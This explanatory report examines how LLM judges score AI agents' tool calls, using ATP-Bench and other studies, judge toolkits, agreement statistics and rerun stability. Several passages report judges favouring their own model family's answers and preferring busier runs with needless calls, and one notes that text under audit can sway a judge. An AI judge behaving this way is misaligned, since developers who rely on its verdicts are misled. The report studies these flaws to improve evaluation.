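The models in ATP-Bench show how much a single figure can hide.

| Model | Success Rate | Missed Images | Final Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.77% | 0.49 | 79.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.77% | 1.19 | 69.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.86% | 0.99 | 69.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.13% | 1.68 | 53.22 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 18.34% | 2.16 | 28.97 |
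| InternVL3.5-14B | 10.12% | 1.62 | 49.09 |

The two Claude models have almost the same Final Score. A larger share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's calls succeeded, but it missed more pictures, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that it calls tools more cautiously. A developer might prefer it if readers complain about irrelevant pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4 if they complain about long stretches of text without pictures.

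The two weakest models need different fixes. LLaMA-3.2-11B often makes no calls and needs to use tools more, while InternVL3.5-14B makes many calls that software cannot run and needs to format them correctly.

Even the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got its highest Success Rate (87.86%) and its lowest Final Score (73.07) in the same category, travel questions. It also missed more pictures there than in any other category, 1.31 per response. A developer who looked only at the Success Rate would conclude that travel was its strongest subject.

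Wu and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared models' decisions about using web search and calculators. GPT-5.5 made needless calls and also missed calls it needed, whereas GPT-OSS-120B was good at recognising when it needed a tool but poor at telling whether the tool would help. An overall accuracy figure would not have shown this difference.

The averages in the table also depend on how much each category counts. Liu and colleagues give all eight categories equal weight, although there are 1,960 recipe questions and only 196 about academic papers. One academic question therefore affects the average ten times as much as one recipe question.

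Giving each subject equal weight can change the order of the models. Grok-4.1 has a higher average Final Score than GPT-5 under this weighting, 68.18 to 67.18. If every question counted equally instead, GPT-5 would lead by about 68.2 to 67.6, because it did better on recipes, the largest subject, while Grok-4.1's biggest advantage was on renovation, one of the smallest. Weighting subjects equally suits a developer who cares about all eight. For an assistant that mainly answers cooking questions, the recipe score is more useful than either average.

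### Scores in other evaluation tools

Toolkits for testing agents summarise tool calls in other ways. For example, an agent handling a refund might fetch the customer's order twice, check that the customer is entitled to a refund and then pay it. The only mistake is the second lookup.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, has a judge that marks each call yes (1) or no (0) and gives its reasons. It should mark the second lookup no and the other three calls yes. The developer can see which call went wrong but has to read the reasons to learn what kind of mistake it was, because one verdict covers the need for the call, the choice of tool and the timing. Another judge checks the inputs, also with a yes or no.

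The documentation recommends the first judge for detecting skipped calls, among other things. But the judge returns one result per call, and the troubleshooting advice for an empty list of results is to check that the record includes tool calls. If the agent had promised a refund without calling any tool, the judge would have had nothing to mark. The judge could still mark the payment as premature if the agent made some calls but skipped the eligibility check.

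MLflow, a platform for developing AI applications, uses separate judges for two questions that the Strands judge combines. Its *ToolCallCorrectness Judge* assesses whether the tools and their inputs suit the request, and its *ToolCallEfficiency Judge* checks for redundant calls. The refund agent would probably pass the first and fail the second. The efficiency judge reads all the calls together, so it should detect duplicates that the Precision Inspector can miss when it fills in a separate record for each call.

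However, each MLflow judge gives a single yes or no for the whole run. An agent with one redundant call in twenty gets the same "no" as an agent with fifteen, and the developer has to read the explanation to tell them apart. The judges also need at least one tool call in the record.

A developer can instead give MLflow a list of expected calls and have a program look for an exact match. In the MLflow source code, the program first compares the number of calls made with the number expected. If the agent skipped the eligibility check and made only two of three expected calls, the program reports both totals without naming the missing call. It lists missing and unexpected calls only when the totals agree and the order doesn't matter.

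Graded scales can distinguish a small fault from a large one, and Microsoft has moved its judge, Tool Call Accuracy, to a graded scale. The version in Microsoft's *Agent evaluators (preview)* gave a yes or no for each call and reported the share that passed, so the refund agent would have scored 0.75. In *Agent evaluators (preview) (classic)*, the judge gives the whole run a mark from 1 to 5, based on the relevance of the tools, their inputs, and the number of missing or excess calls. The output also lists the details for each tool.

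By default, a mark of 3 or more is a pass. If a developer keeps only the pass-or-fail result, a flawless run and a run that just reaches 3 look the same. The pass mark also has to fit the scale. The documentation for the older version gave a default of 3 even though scores ran from 0 to 1, so no agent could reach it; the sample output used 0.8. If an agent uses a tool that the newer judge cannot assess, Microsoft records a pass with an explanation, which inflates the pass rate unless the developer filters those runs out.

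Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* adds two stricter judges to the one that gives a 1–5 mark. The first passes or fails the assistant's selection of tools, including any unnecessary ones, and the second requires every input to meet six criteria. A developer who uses all three can tell whether a low mark came from the choice of tools or from their inputs.

An average of several marks keeps more detail but can hide a serious fault. *Agent Seer* (2026), a system that creates test scenarios for agents, has an LLM judge give marks from 0 to 10 for need, choice of tool, order and inputs. The mark for inputs is an average of six parts. If the name of an input is wrong, the judge must also give zero for its value, type and format, so that one critical error has a large effect on the mark.

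Suppose the refund agent makes no redundant calls this time but labels the payment "sum" when the tool expects "amount". The name also gets zero and the two remaining parts get full marks, so the mark for inputs falls to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average with three perfect marks is still 0.83, although the software may reject the payment and leave the customer without a refund. A developer can prevent such a high score by making correct input names a gate, so that a payment with a wrong name scores zero however well the agent chose and timed it.

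## How well the verdicts agree with people, rules and reference answers

A Success Rate is calculated from the judge's verdicts, so it is wrong if the judge passes useless pictures or fails useful ones, even when a program adds up the verdicts correctly.

### People who read the judge's report

Liu and colleagues sampled 400 queries across the ten models and asked annotators to rate their agreement with each of the three ATP-Bench judges' reports from 0 to 2. Agreement was 84.00% for the Precision Inspector, 85.88% for the Recall Inspector and 88.00% for the Chief Judge.

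Liu and colleagues don't explain how the ratings became percentages. The second figure, 85.88%, doesn't match any whole number of reports out of 400, but it does match 687 points out of a possible 800, so the percentages are probably points awarded as a share of the maximum. If so, and if each report got one rating, the Precision Inspector's 84% could mean that the annotators fully agreed with only 68% of its reports and partly agreed with the rest.

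There is also no separate figure for each check. A report on a response with four calls contains 24 verdicts but gets a single rating. Most verdicts on format and position are easy, so a report can look mostly right even if the judge was wrong about necessity, which decides whether the call passes.

An annotator's agreement with the judge is weaker evidence when they review a finished verdict than when they label blind, because they start from the judge's answer and need a reason to reject it. For example, an annotator who reads the judge's reason for passing the festival picture in the Lake Suwa response may well accept it, but might have failed the picture if given only the response and the six checks. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of language models that recommend films and products, acknowledges this weakness in its own study, where the labelling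 form displayed the judge's verdict, "which anchors toward it".

In a blind study, annotators would mark each call before seeing any report, and a program would compare their marks with the judge's on each check. Agreement would probably be lower than 84%, though nobody can tell by how much.

### People who saw the finished pages

Liu and colleagues also collected human ratings after running the tools, and compared the resulting ranking of the ten models with the judges' ranking. They used the Spearman correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings agree. When there are no ties, it is

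ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

The correlation with human ratings was 0.89 for the Final Score and 0.83 for Missed Images. Two rankings of ten models that are identical except for a swap between two models three places apart also have a correlation of 0.89.

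This is better evidence than the agreement study because people assessed the pages themselves. However, Liu and colleagues left out Success Rate, the measure that comes directly from the Precision Inspector. They explain that a badly written call produces no picture, so people looking at the finished page have nothing to fault. This reason is sound, as the misleadingly low count of unsuitable pictures for InternVL3.5-14B showed, but they could have limited the comparison to calls that did produce a picture. Because they did not, the Precision Inspector has no human comparison of its own, and the Final Score depends only partly on its report.

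A correlation between rankings is also weak evidence that individual verdicts are correct. If the judge wrongly failed one good call in ten for every model, all the Success Rates would be too low, but the ranking would stay the same.

### Comparing tools with the reference answers

The judges don't use the benchmark's reference answers, so Liu and colleagues could use those answers as a separate check. For each question, they compared the set of tools in the model's response with the set in the reference answer. Suppose the response uses reference and diffusion, and the reference answer uses reference and search. One of the response's two tools is in the reference answer, so precision is 1/2. The response has one of the two expected tools, so recall is also 1/2. The F1-score combines the two:

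F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The correlation between the models' F1-scores and their Final Scores is 0.879, which Liu and colleagues describe as close agreement. Without the two weakest models, LLaMA-3.2-11B and InternVL3.5-14B, the published scores give a correlation of 0.79.

The closest comparison for the Precision Inspector is between Success Rate and tool-set precision. Liu and colleagues do not report the correlation between the two, but their published scores are enough to calculate it.

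| Model | Rank by Success Rate | Rank by tool-set precision | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok-4.1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 50, so the correlation is 1 − 300 ÷ 990, or about 0.70. The bottom two models have precisions of 12.42% and 5.00%, while every other model is above 80%, so they would rank last on almost any measure. Without them, the sum is still 50 but only 8 models remain, and the correlation falls to 1 − 300 ÷ 504, or about 0.40.

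The judge could be right despite the correlation of 0.40, because the two measures count different things. Tool-set precision doesn't account for how often the model called a tool, which picture it asked for or where it put the tag. Qwen2.5-VL-72B ranks fourth on precision because it usually picked tools that the reference answer also used, but eighth on Success Rate because it often gave them the wrong parameters. GPT-5 ranks first on precision, perhaps because it rarely used anything except the reference tool and so had few chances to add an unexpected one.

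The reference answers therefore support the judge's separation of very weak models from the rest, but give little support to its ranking of the other eight. With so few models, changing one or two ranks would noticeably alter the correlation.

### When the judge sees the reference answer

A developer could also give the judge the reference answer. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) mainly studied voice assistants, which they tested by converting written requests into speech. They also compared verdicts with and without a reference answer to find out whether a judge could do without one, because companies seldom have reference answers for their own customers' conversations.

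GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged three assistants on 313 requests that needed a tool. Under the prompt without a reference, the judges were to reply 1 if the assistant picked the right tool, or correctly made no call because no tool was relevant, and 0 otherwise.

All three assistants scored higher when the judges had no reference answer, although the assistants' ranking stayed broadly the same. In one case, a user asked about the capital of Jamaica. The assistant replied that it was Kingston and described the city correctly, but the reference answer was a search for "capital of Jamaica". Both judges marked the response wrong when they had the reference and right when they didn't.

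In this example the reference is too strict, since the assistant knew the answer. Laskar and colleagues suggest that this happens more widely, with judges penalising reasonable responses for small departures from a reference. Alternatively, judges without a reference may be too lenient and accept answers that should have used a tool. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the scores alone.

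In another conversation, a user asked for a hotel in Portland, and the assistant asked for dates and preferences before searching. The reference answer was to search immediately. When judging without the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the assistant's question and GPT-5 rejected it. The human annotators agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Two experts reviewed 200 cases in which the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, disagreed. They preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict in 52% of cases and GPT-5's in 48%, so neither judge was clearly better. A developer who relied on either one in these cases would have got a verdict the experts rejected about half the time. The sample contains no cases in which the judges agreed, so it doesn't show how often both were wrong.

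Laskar and colleagues also tested open models as judges, for companies that can't send customer data to an outside provider. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with the two commercial judges on 80% or more of verdicts, and the 32-billion-parameter version agreed on more than 85%. These figures measure how often the open models match the commercial judges, including when the commercial judges are wrong.

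### Checking judges against a rule

Some researchers design tasks so that a program can decide most of the verdict. Harsh Soni did this in *ToolFailBench*, published in July 2026. Its 1,000 tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, with nine tools for each field. A quarter of the tasks need no tool.

The tools are simulated. On tasks that need a tool, it deliberately returns a different value from the one a model probably learned in training. For example, a tool might return a share price of $247.83 when the model learned a price of about $180. If the model calls the tool and still answers $180, it has ignored the result.

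For tasks that need a tool, a response counts as clean if the model calls the right tool and reports the result faithfully. Otherwise, the model has skipped the tool, ignored the result or made up data. For tasks that don't need a tool, the mistakes are calling one anyway and giving a wrong answer without one.

Each response gets three labels, one from a program and two from LLM judges. The program applies fixed rules, such as checking whether the model made a call and whether the returned value appears in the answer. The judges label the same record. Qwen3.5-397B works through a decision tree, and GLM-4.7 has to find evidence in the record for its choice. The final label is the majority label, or the program's label if all three differ.

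Of the 19 models in the main results, Grok-4.3 did best, with clean tool use on 86.33% of the tasks that needed a tool. It skipped the tool on most of the rest. Seventeen models each made a call on at most 1.61% of the tasks that needed no tool, but Llama-3.1-70B did so on 77.73% and Llama-3.1-8B on 98.39%. Model size does not explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-72B, about the same size as the larger Llama model, made no unnecessary calls.

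Average clean tool use rose modestly, from 71.05% when the program scored responses alone to 75.02% when the program and two judges decided by majority vote. The judges overruled the program on 8.4% of responses, often because a model had reported the right value in different words. Soni compares the three raters only with one another, so both judges could be making the same mistake when they overrule the program.

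| Mistake | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a needed tool | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Ignoring the result | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Adding invented data | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Calling a tool unnecessarily | 0.95 | 0.23 |

Unnecessary calls have the highest raw agreement and by far the lowest kappa.

### Why 95% agreement can give a low kappa

The reason lies in how kappa allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

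Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. Suppose two raters check 100 tool calls and flag the ones they consider unnecessary.

| | Second rater flags | Second rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 1 | 2 |
| First rater passes | 3 | 94 |

The two raters agree on 95 of the 100 calls. But the first flags only 3% of calls and the second 4%, so they would agree on most calls even if they flagged them at random. The chance of both flagging a call would be 0.03 × 0.04, and the chance of both passing it 0.97 × 0.96, for a total chance of agreement of 0.9324. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.9324) ÷ (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26.

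The low value reflects real disagreement, since the raters agree on only one of the six calls that either of them flagged. A judge that passed every call would agree with the second rater on 96 of the 100 calls, more often than the first rater does, but it would never find a bad call and its kappa would be 0.

The same 95% agreement would be impressive if unnecessary calls were common. Suppose the raters agree on flagging 47 calls and passing 48, and disagree on the same five. Chance agreement is then only 0.50, and kappa is 0.90.

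*ToolFailBench* reports agreement of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.23, which together imply chance agreement of about 0.935. For a yes-or-no label, this means the raters marked only about 3% of cases "unnecessary". This is consistent with Soni's explanation that kappa is low because the label is rare. That explanation fits 17 of the models but not the two Llama models, and Soni doesn't explain how the figure combines them.

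A low kappa based on a few flagged calls is also imprecise, since one more call flagged by both raters could change it considerably. A developer who wants to test a judge on unnecessary calls should collect many examples of them and report how the raters judged those calls, alongside overall agreement.

A high kappa here would not show that the judges can recognise an unnecessary call, because their prompts state whether the task needs a tool. The Qwen judge's decision tree also labels any call on a no-tool task as unnecessary. The judges only have to detect that a call took place, so a disagreement is more likely to come from an error in following the instructions than from a different assessment of what the task needed.

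### Choosing the better of two runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that have to work out for themselves whether a tool was needed. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of agent runs. Both runs in a pair have the same request and tools, and the judge chooses the better run. Each judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, so a judge that always picks the first run scores 50%.

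Qwen-Plus had the highest average of any judge, 69.96%, across the benchmark's seven groups of tasks. One group of 275 pairs covers requests for which no tool is useful or the necessary tool is missing. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on that group, at 75.55%, followed by GPT-5 at 69.73%. Qwen-Plus scored 63.73%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues found that judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary calls to one that answered directly. They call this "effort bias", because the judges seem to treat more tool use as more help. A judge with this bias would pass calls that a necessity check should catch. Comparing two runs may make the bias worse, since the judge sees the busier run beside a plainer one, but they did not test judges like the Precision Inspector that mark each call separately.

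Input length also affected the judges' accuracy, which was fairly stable below about 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. This matters when comparing two long runs, because the judge has to read both at once.

These scores probably understate how well judges would do on ordinary cases, because the researchers deliberately included worse runs that are hard to spot, some made by introducing a single fault into a good run. They used a panel of LLM judges to decide which run in each pair was better. To check the panel's choices, two people independently chose the better run in 291 pairs. Their kappa ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests, and was 0.81 for the group with irrelevant or missing tools. People can therefore agree on which run is better, but these kappas don't measure whether they agree with the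 panel.

A judge that is right about 70% of the time on hard pairs can still be useful. On BFCL v4, a separate test of tool use, Wang, Hu and colleagues had an agent try each task four times and let Qwen-Plus pick one attempt. The agent's score rose from 48.71 to 55.14. Picking at random would have given 49.32, and always picking the best attempt would have given 61.47.

### When most flags are wrong

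When bad calls are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can flag more good calls than bad ones. Its sensitivity is the share of bad calls it flags, and its specificity is the share of good calls it passes.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 5% of an assistant's calls are bad. Out of 2,000 calls, 100 are bad and 1,900 are good.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
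| 100 bad calls | 80 | 20 |
| 1,900 good calls | 95 | 1,805 |

The judge flags 175 of the 2,000 calls, and 95 of those flags (54%) are wrong. A developer who removed every flagged call would delete more good calls than bad ones. The measured rate of bad calls, 8.75%, is also too high.

If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects the rate:

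true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0375 ÷ 0.75, which is 5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula to LLM judges and show that the uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. With the judge in this example, the measured rate of bad calls is too high when fewer than 20% of calls are bad and too low when more are. An assistant with 40% bad calls would appear to have 35%. The judge's mistakes therefore shrink the measured difference between a good assistant and a poor one, so a true gap of 35 percentage points would appear as about 26.

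To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people must label a sample of calls that the judge has also marked. Lee and colleagues give a method for calculating a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the true rate) that allows for the limited size of both this sample and the main test. In one of their examples, with a less accurate judge, an interval less than 10 percentage points wide requires about 200 labelled cases. They suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad cases first, then concentrating on whichever kind would narrow the interval more.

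When bad calls are rare, the corrected rate is most sensitive to errors in the estimated specificity. In the example, if the judge's sensitivity were estimated from the labelled sample as 70% instead of 80%, the corrected rate would be 5.8%, still close to the true rate. Estimating specificity as 93% instead of 95% would give a corrected rate of 2.4%.

The formula can even produce a negative rate, which is impossible. For example, if the specificity estimated from the sample were 91%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. Three of the four corrected rates in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* were negative, and the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, replaces negative results with zero, which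 is a possible rate but adds no information about the true one.

A judge with low sensitivity, by contrast, misses many faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the types of fault. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true fault rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's specificity. If it flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less whatever the true rate is, and only human checks can show how many faults it missed.

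Correcting the rate doesn't correct the individual verdicts. In the example, the developer would know that about 5% of calls are bad but still not know which 95 of the 175 flags are wrong. A measured rate can also be nearly right when many verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The judge in the study of recommendations made 24 mistakes on its labelled sample, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other. Its rate was therefore off by only four percentage points.

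The published results don't give enough information to apply the formula to the Success Rates in ATP-Bench. The human study measured agreement with whole reports, not the share of bad calls the Precision Inspector caught or the share of good calls it passed.

Comparing two assistants is harder still, because the judge may be better at spotting one assistant's mistakes than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models' answers to exam questions. One measure of a judge's usefulness is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.18 when grading Gemma 3 12B's. When Fiedler used a single set of human labels to correct both models' results, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high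 confidence.

The same could happen with tool calls. Most of InternVL3.5-14B's bad calls have broken tags, which are easy to detect, while GPT-5's are more often unnecessary, which is a matter of judgment. A developer who wants to correct both models' rates should therefore have people label a sample of calls from each.

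## How the verdicts change with the judge and its prompt

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced all the main scores in ATP-Bench. To find out how much the scores depend on the choice of judge, Liu and colleagues had two other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, also mark eight models' answers to 800 questions. The table shows the Success Rate each judge gave.

| Model under test | Claude judge | Gemini judge | GPT-5 judge |
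|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.65% | 80.95% | 89.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.48% | 77.31% | 89.75% |
| Grok-4.1 | 81.28% | 71.55% | 89.50% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 75.74% | 65.69% | 83.37% |
| GPT-4o | 69.87% | 63.05% | 83.41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.44% | 39.06% | 61.56% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 25.47% | 25.35% | 66.72% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 6.83% | 11.46% | 68.30% |

The Claude and Gemini judges rank the eight models identically (Spearman correlation of 1). The GPT-5 judge's ranking has a correlation of 0.88 with theirs, mainly because it places InternVL3.5-14B sixth instead of last and Qwen2.5-VL-72B last instead of sixth.

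The scores themselves agree much less. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to calibration, meaning how generously each judge scores. But the gap between judges varies with the model being judged. The GPT-5 judge scores Gemini 3 Pro 9 points higher than the Gemini judge does, and InternVL3.5-14B 57 points higher.

It also scores its top three models within 0.34 points of each other, which is about 11 calls out of 3,200 if each response contains four. It ranks them in the same order as the other judges do, but a few different verdicts would have changed the order.

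Counts of missed pictures also vary by judge. In Gemini 3 Pro's responses, the Claude judge found an average of 1.85, the GPT-5 judge 1.48 and the Gemini judge 0.55.

### Why a ranking can survive when a threshold cannot

If a new judge gave every model 15 more points, or halved every gap between models, the ranking would stay the same, but different models might pass a fixed threshold.

If a company accepted only assistants with a Success Rate above 60%, five of the eight models would pass under the Claude judge, five under the Gemini judge and all eight under the GPT-5 judge. With a threshold of 80%, three would pass under the Claude judge, one under the Gemini judge and five under the GPT-5 judge. Even judges that rank the models identically can disagree about which ones pass. With a threshold of 50%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B passes under the Claude judge and fails under the Gemini judge.

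A developer therefore has to set the threshold for a particular judge, for example by having people mark some responses and finding the score that corresponds to acceptable work. If the judge changes, the developer has to do this again.

### Faults that the GPT-5 judge probably let through

The GPT-5 judge gave InternVL3.5-14B a Success Rate of 68.30%, so it must have passed at least that share of the model's calls on format. In the main test, the Gemini judge passed only 27.95% on format. If the Gemini judge was roughly right, the GPT-5 judge accepted broken tags in at least 40% of the model's calls, and a parser would have caught them.

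This is an inference, since Liu and colleagues don't break down the GPT-5 judge's verdicts by check, and the format figure comes from the full benchmark, not the 800 questions. The Gemini judge might instead have been too strict. But when Liu and colleagues ran the tools, people found an average of 1.37 missing pictures in InternVL3.5-14B's responses, more than in any other model's. They also rated its pages lowest, at 1.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both results suggest that many of the tags really were broken.

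The GPT-5 judge also seems to have been more lenient about necessity. It gave LLaMA-3.2-11B a Success Rate of 66.72%, so it must have judged at least that share of the model's pictures necessary. The Gemini judge passed only 44.99% on necessity in the main test. Settling this disagreement requires someone to decide whether the pictures help, which a parser can't do.

### Favouritism towards a judge's own family

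Judges may also favour related models from their own developer. The Final Scores give a slight indication of this. The Gemini judge puts Gemini 3 Pro 8.5 points ahead of the next model, while the Claude judge puts it only 3.6 points ahead. The GPT-5 judge ranks Grok-4.1 first.

Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 8.5 points under the Gemini judge, by 3.8 under the Claude judge and by 0.2 under the GPT-5 judge. The difference between the first two figures could arise because one or both judges favour their own family's model, or because they give different weight to faults such as a missing picture. The GPT-5 judge belongs to neither family, but its scores can't show which explanation is right because all eight models fall within 18 points, compared with 49 under the Gemini judge.

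Human ratings suggest that Gemini 3 Pro deserved first place. People rated its finished pages 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those of Grok-4.1, the next best of the eight, 3.53. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, that lead is 9 points, close to the Gemini judge's 8.5. The comparison is rough, because people may use a five-point scale differently and they rated different responses.

The GPT-5 judge's preference for Grok-4.1 can't be a bias toward OpenAI models. It placed GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the test, in a tie with Qwen3-VL-Plus for fourth. The other two judges put GPT-4o three to four points behind Qwen3-VL-Plus, but the scores are so close together that the tie is only weak evidence that the GPT-5 judge favors GPT-4o.

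### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge may score its own family's answers highly because they are better, so a preference for them doesn't by itself show bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four open model families choose between pairs of answers from those families, 9,312 times in all. Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest. The first test was whether each judge preferred its own family's answers to the others. By that test, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased (16 points) and the Yi judge not at all.

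Awuni and colleagues then kept the answers the same and changed the judge:

lift = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other judges. Both judges therefore favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points more than the other judges did. Across the four families, this bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

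One likely reason is familiarity, since a model can predict text from its own family more easily. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this statistically, the family effect shrank by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias.

The Precision Inspector marks separate criteria instead of choosing between answers, which might seem to leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program could also check, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. They calculated

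self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On programming problems, where the judge had to decide whether code would pass a given test, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. Yet 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so a judge can be accurate overall and still be biased in its mistakes.

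Some of GPT-5's ratio might arise because a strong model's mistakes are hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers that were about equally hard to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, but zero in the easiest group. On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was only 1.5, and the margin of error included 1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also favours itself on at least one task. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's work. After an adjustment for quality and for how generously each judge marked, all twelve favoured their own captions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among those with a relatively strong bias. In ATP-Bench, however, it marked tool calls, and it judged its successor rather than itself.

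### Studies that find little or no favouritism

Soni checked for the same bias in *ToolFailBench*, which used a Qwen judge and a GLM judge. The Qwen judge scored the eight Qwen models 5.99 points lower on clean tool use than the GLM judge did, and the other eleven models 6.16 points lower. These gaps are nearly equal, so they give little sign that the Qwen judge favoured its own family.

This is good evidence about that judge on that task, but the task is less subjective than deciding whether a picture is useful. The check would also miss any bias towards Qwen models that both judges shared.

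Other results on whether judges favour their own model family are mixed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference for any of three model families after allowing for the difficulty of the questions and the quality of the answers. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. A developer can't know whether a judge is biased, or by how much, without testing it on the task in question.

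In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names reduced this bias by only about 8%.

### When the same judge changes its mind

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same call at different times, partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. According to earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), judges repeat their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

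A judge's verdicts can vary between runs even at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran four judges at that setting and found variation ranging from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 40% for close calls. Switching to a different judge changed more results than rerunning the same one. Of 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other, the expected winner came out ahead in every rerun of the main judge for 12 pairs, but under every judge for only 8.

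The test closest to the Precision Inspector's task is a spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where a judge marked answers against separate criteria. When it marked 82 of them again, it gave the same verdict on 71.

Averaging partly cancels out random changes in a judge's verdicts. *MÖVE* (2026), a German test of models for public-sector work, had GPT-4o Mini mark the same answers ten times. The averages were steady enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but they varied from run to run by about as much as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

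A judge's random errors cancel out less well in a Success Rate, because one wrong verdict is enough to fail a call. If a judge got each of the six checks wrong 2% of the time at random, it would fail 11% of correct calls but pass only about 2% of calls with one real fault.

The text under audit is part of the judge's prompt and can sway the verdict. *MARO* (2026) cites an experiment in which cues added to a judge's prompt swayed its verdicts.

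### Running the judge several times

A developer can rerun the judge and take the majority verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges choosing between two answers needed 11 runs on average for a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 runs.

Rerunning the judge and taking the majority verdict helps least with the calls that are hardest to judge. Suppose a judge passes the festival picture in the Lake Suwa response 60% of the time. The majority verdict would be a pass 65% of the time with three runs and 75% of the time with eleven. It may be more useful to record that the verdicts were split and have a person look at the picture.

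Reruns also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested judges on school essays, found that they gave very similar scores when rerun but were consistently too harsh or too lenient. In its words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate." Running the GPT-5 judge eleven times therefore won't catch broken tags if it accepts them in every run.

### Leaving to code what code can check

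A program gives the same answer every time and does not favour any model family. *MCP-BENCH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking between a program and an LLM judge. It tests agents on 104 tasks with 250 tools, connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside software. The program checks whether each tool exists, whether the inputs match its specification and whether the call runs. The LLM judge marks the parts that need judgment, such as whether the tool suited the task and whether the agent respected the dependencies between calls.

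In ATP-Bench, a program could check the format of the tags and whether any picture from the documents appears twice, which the rules for the reference answers forbid.

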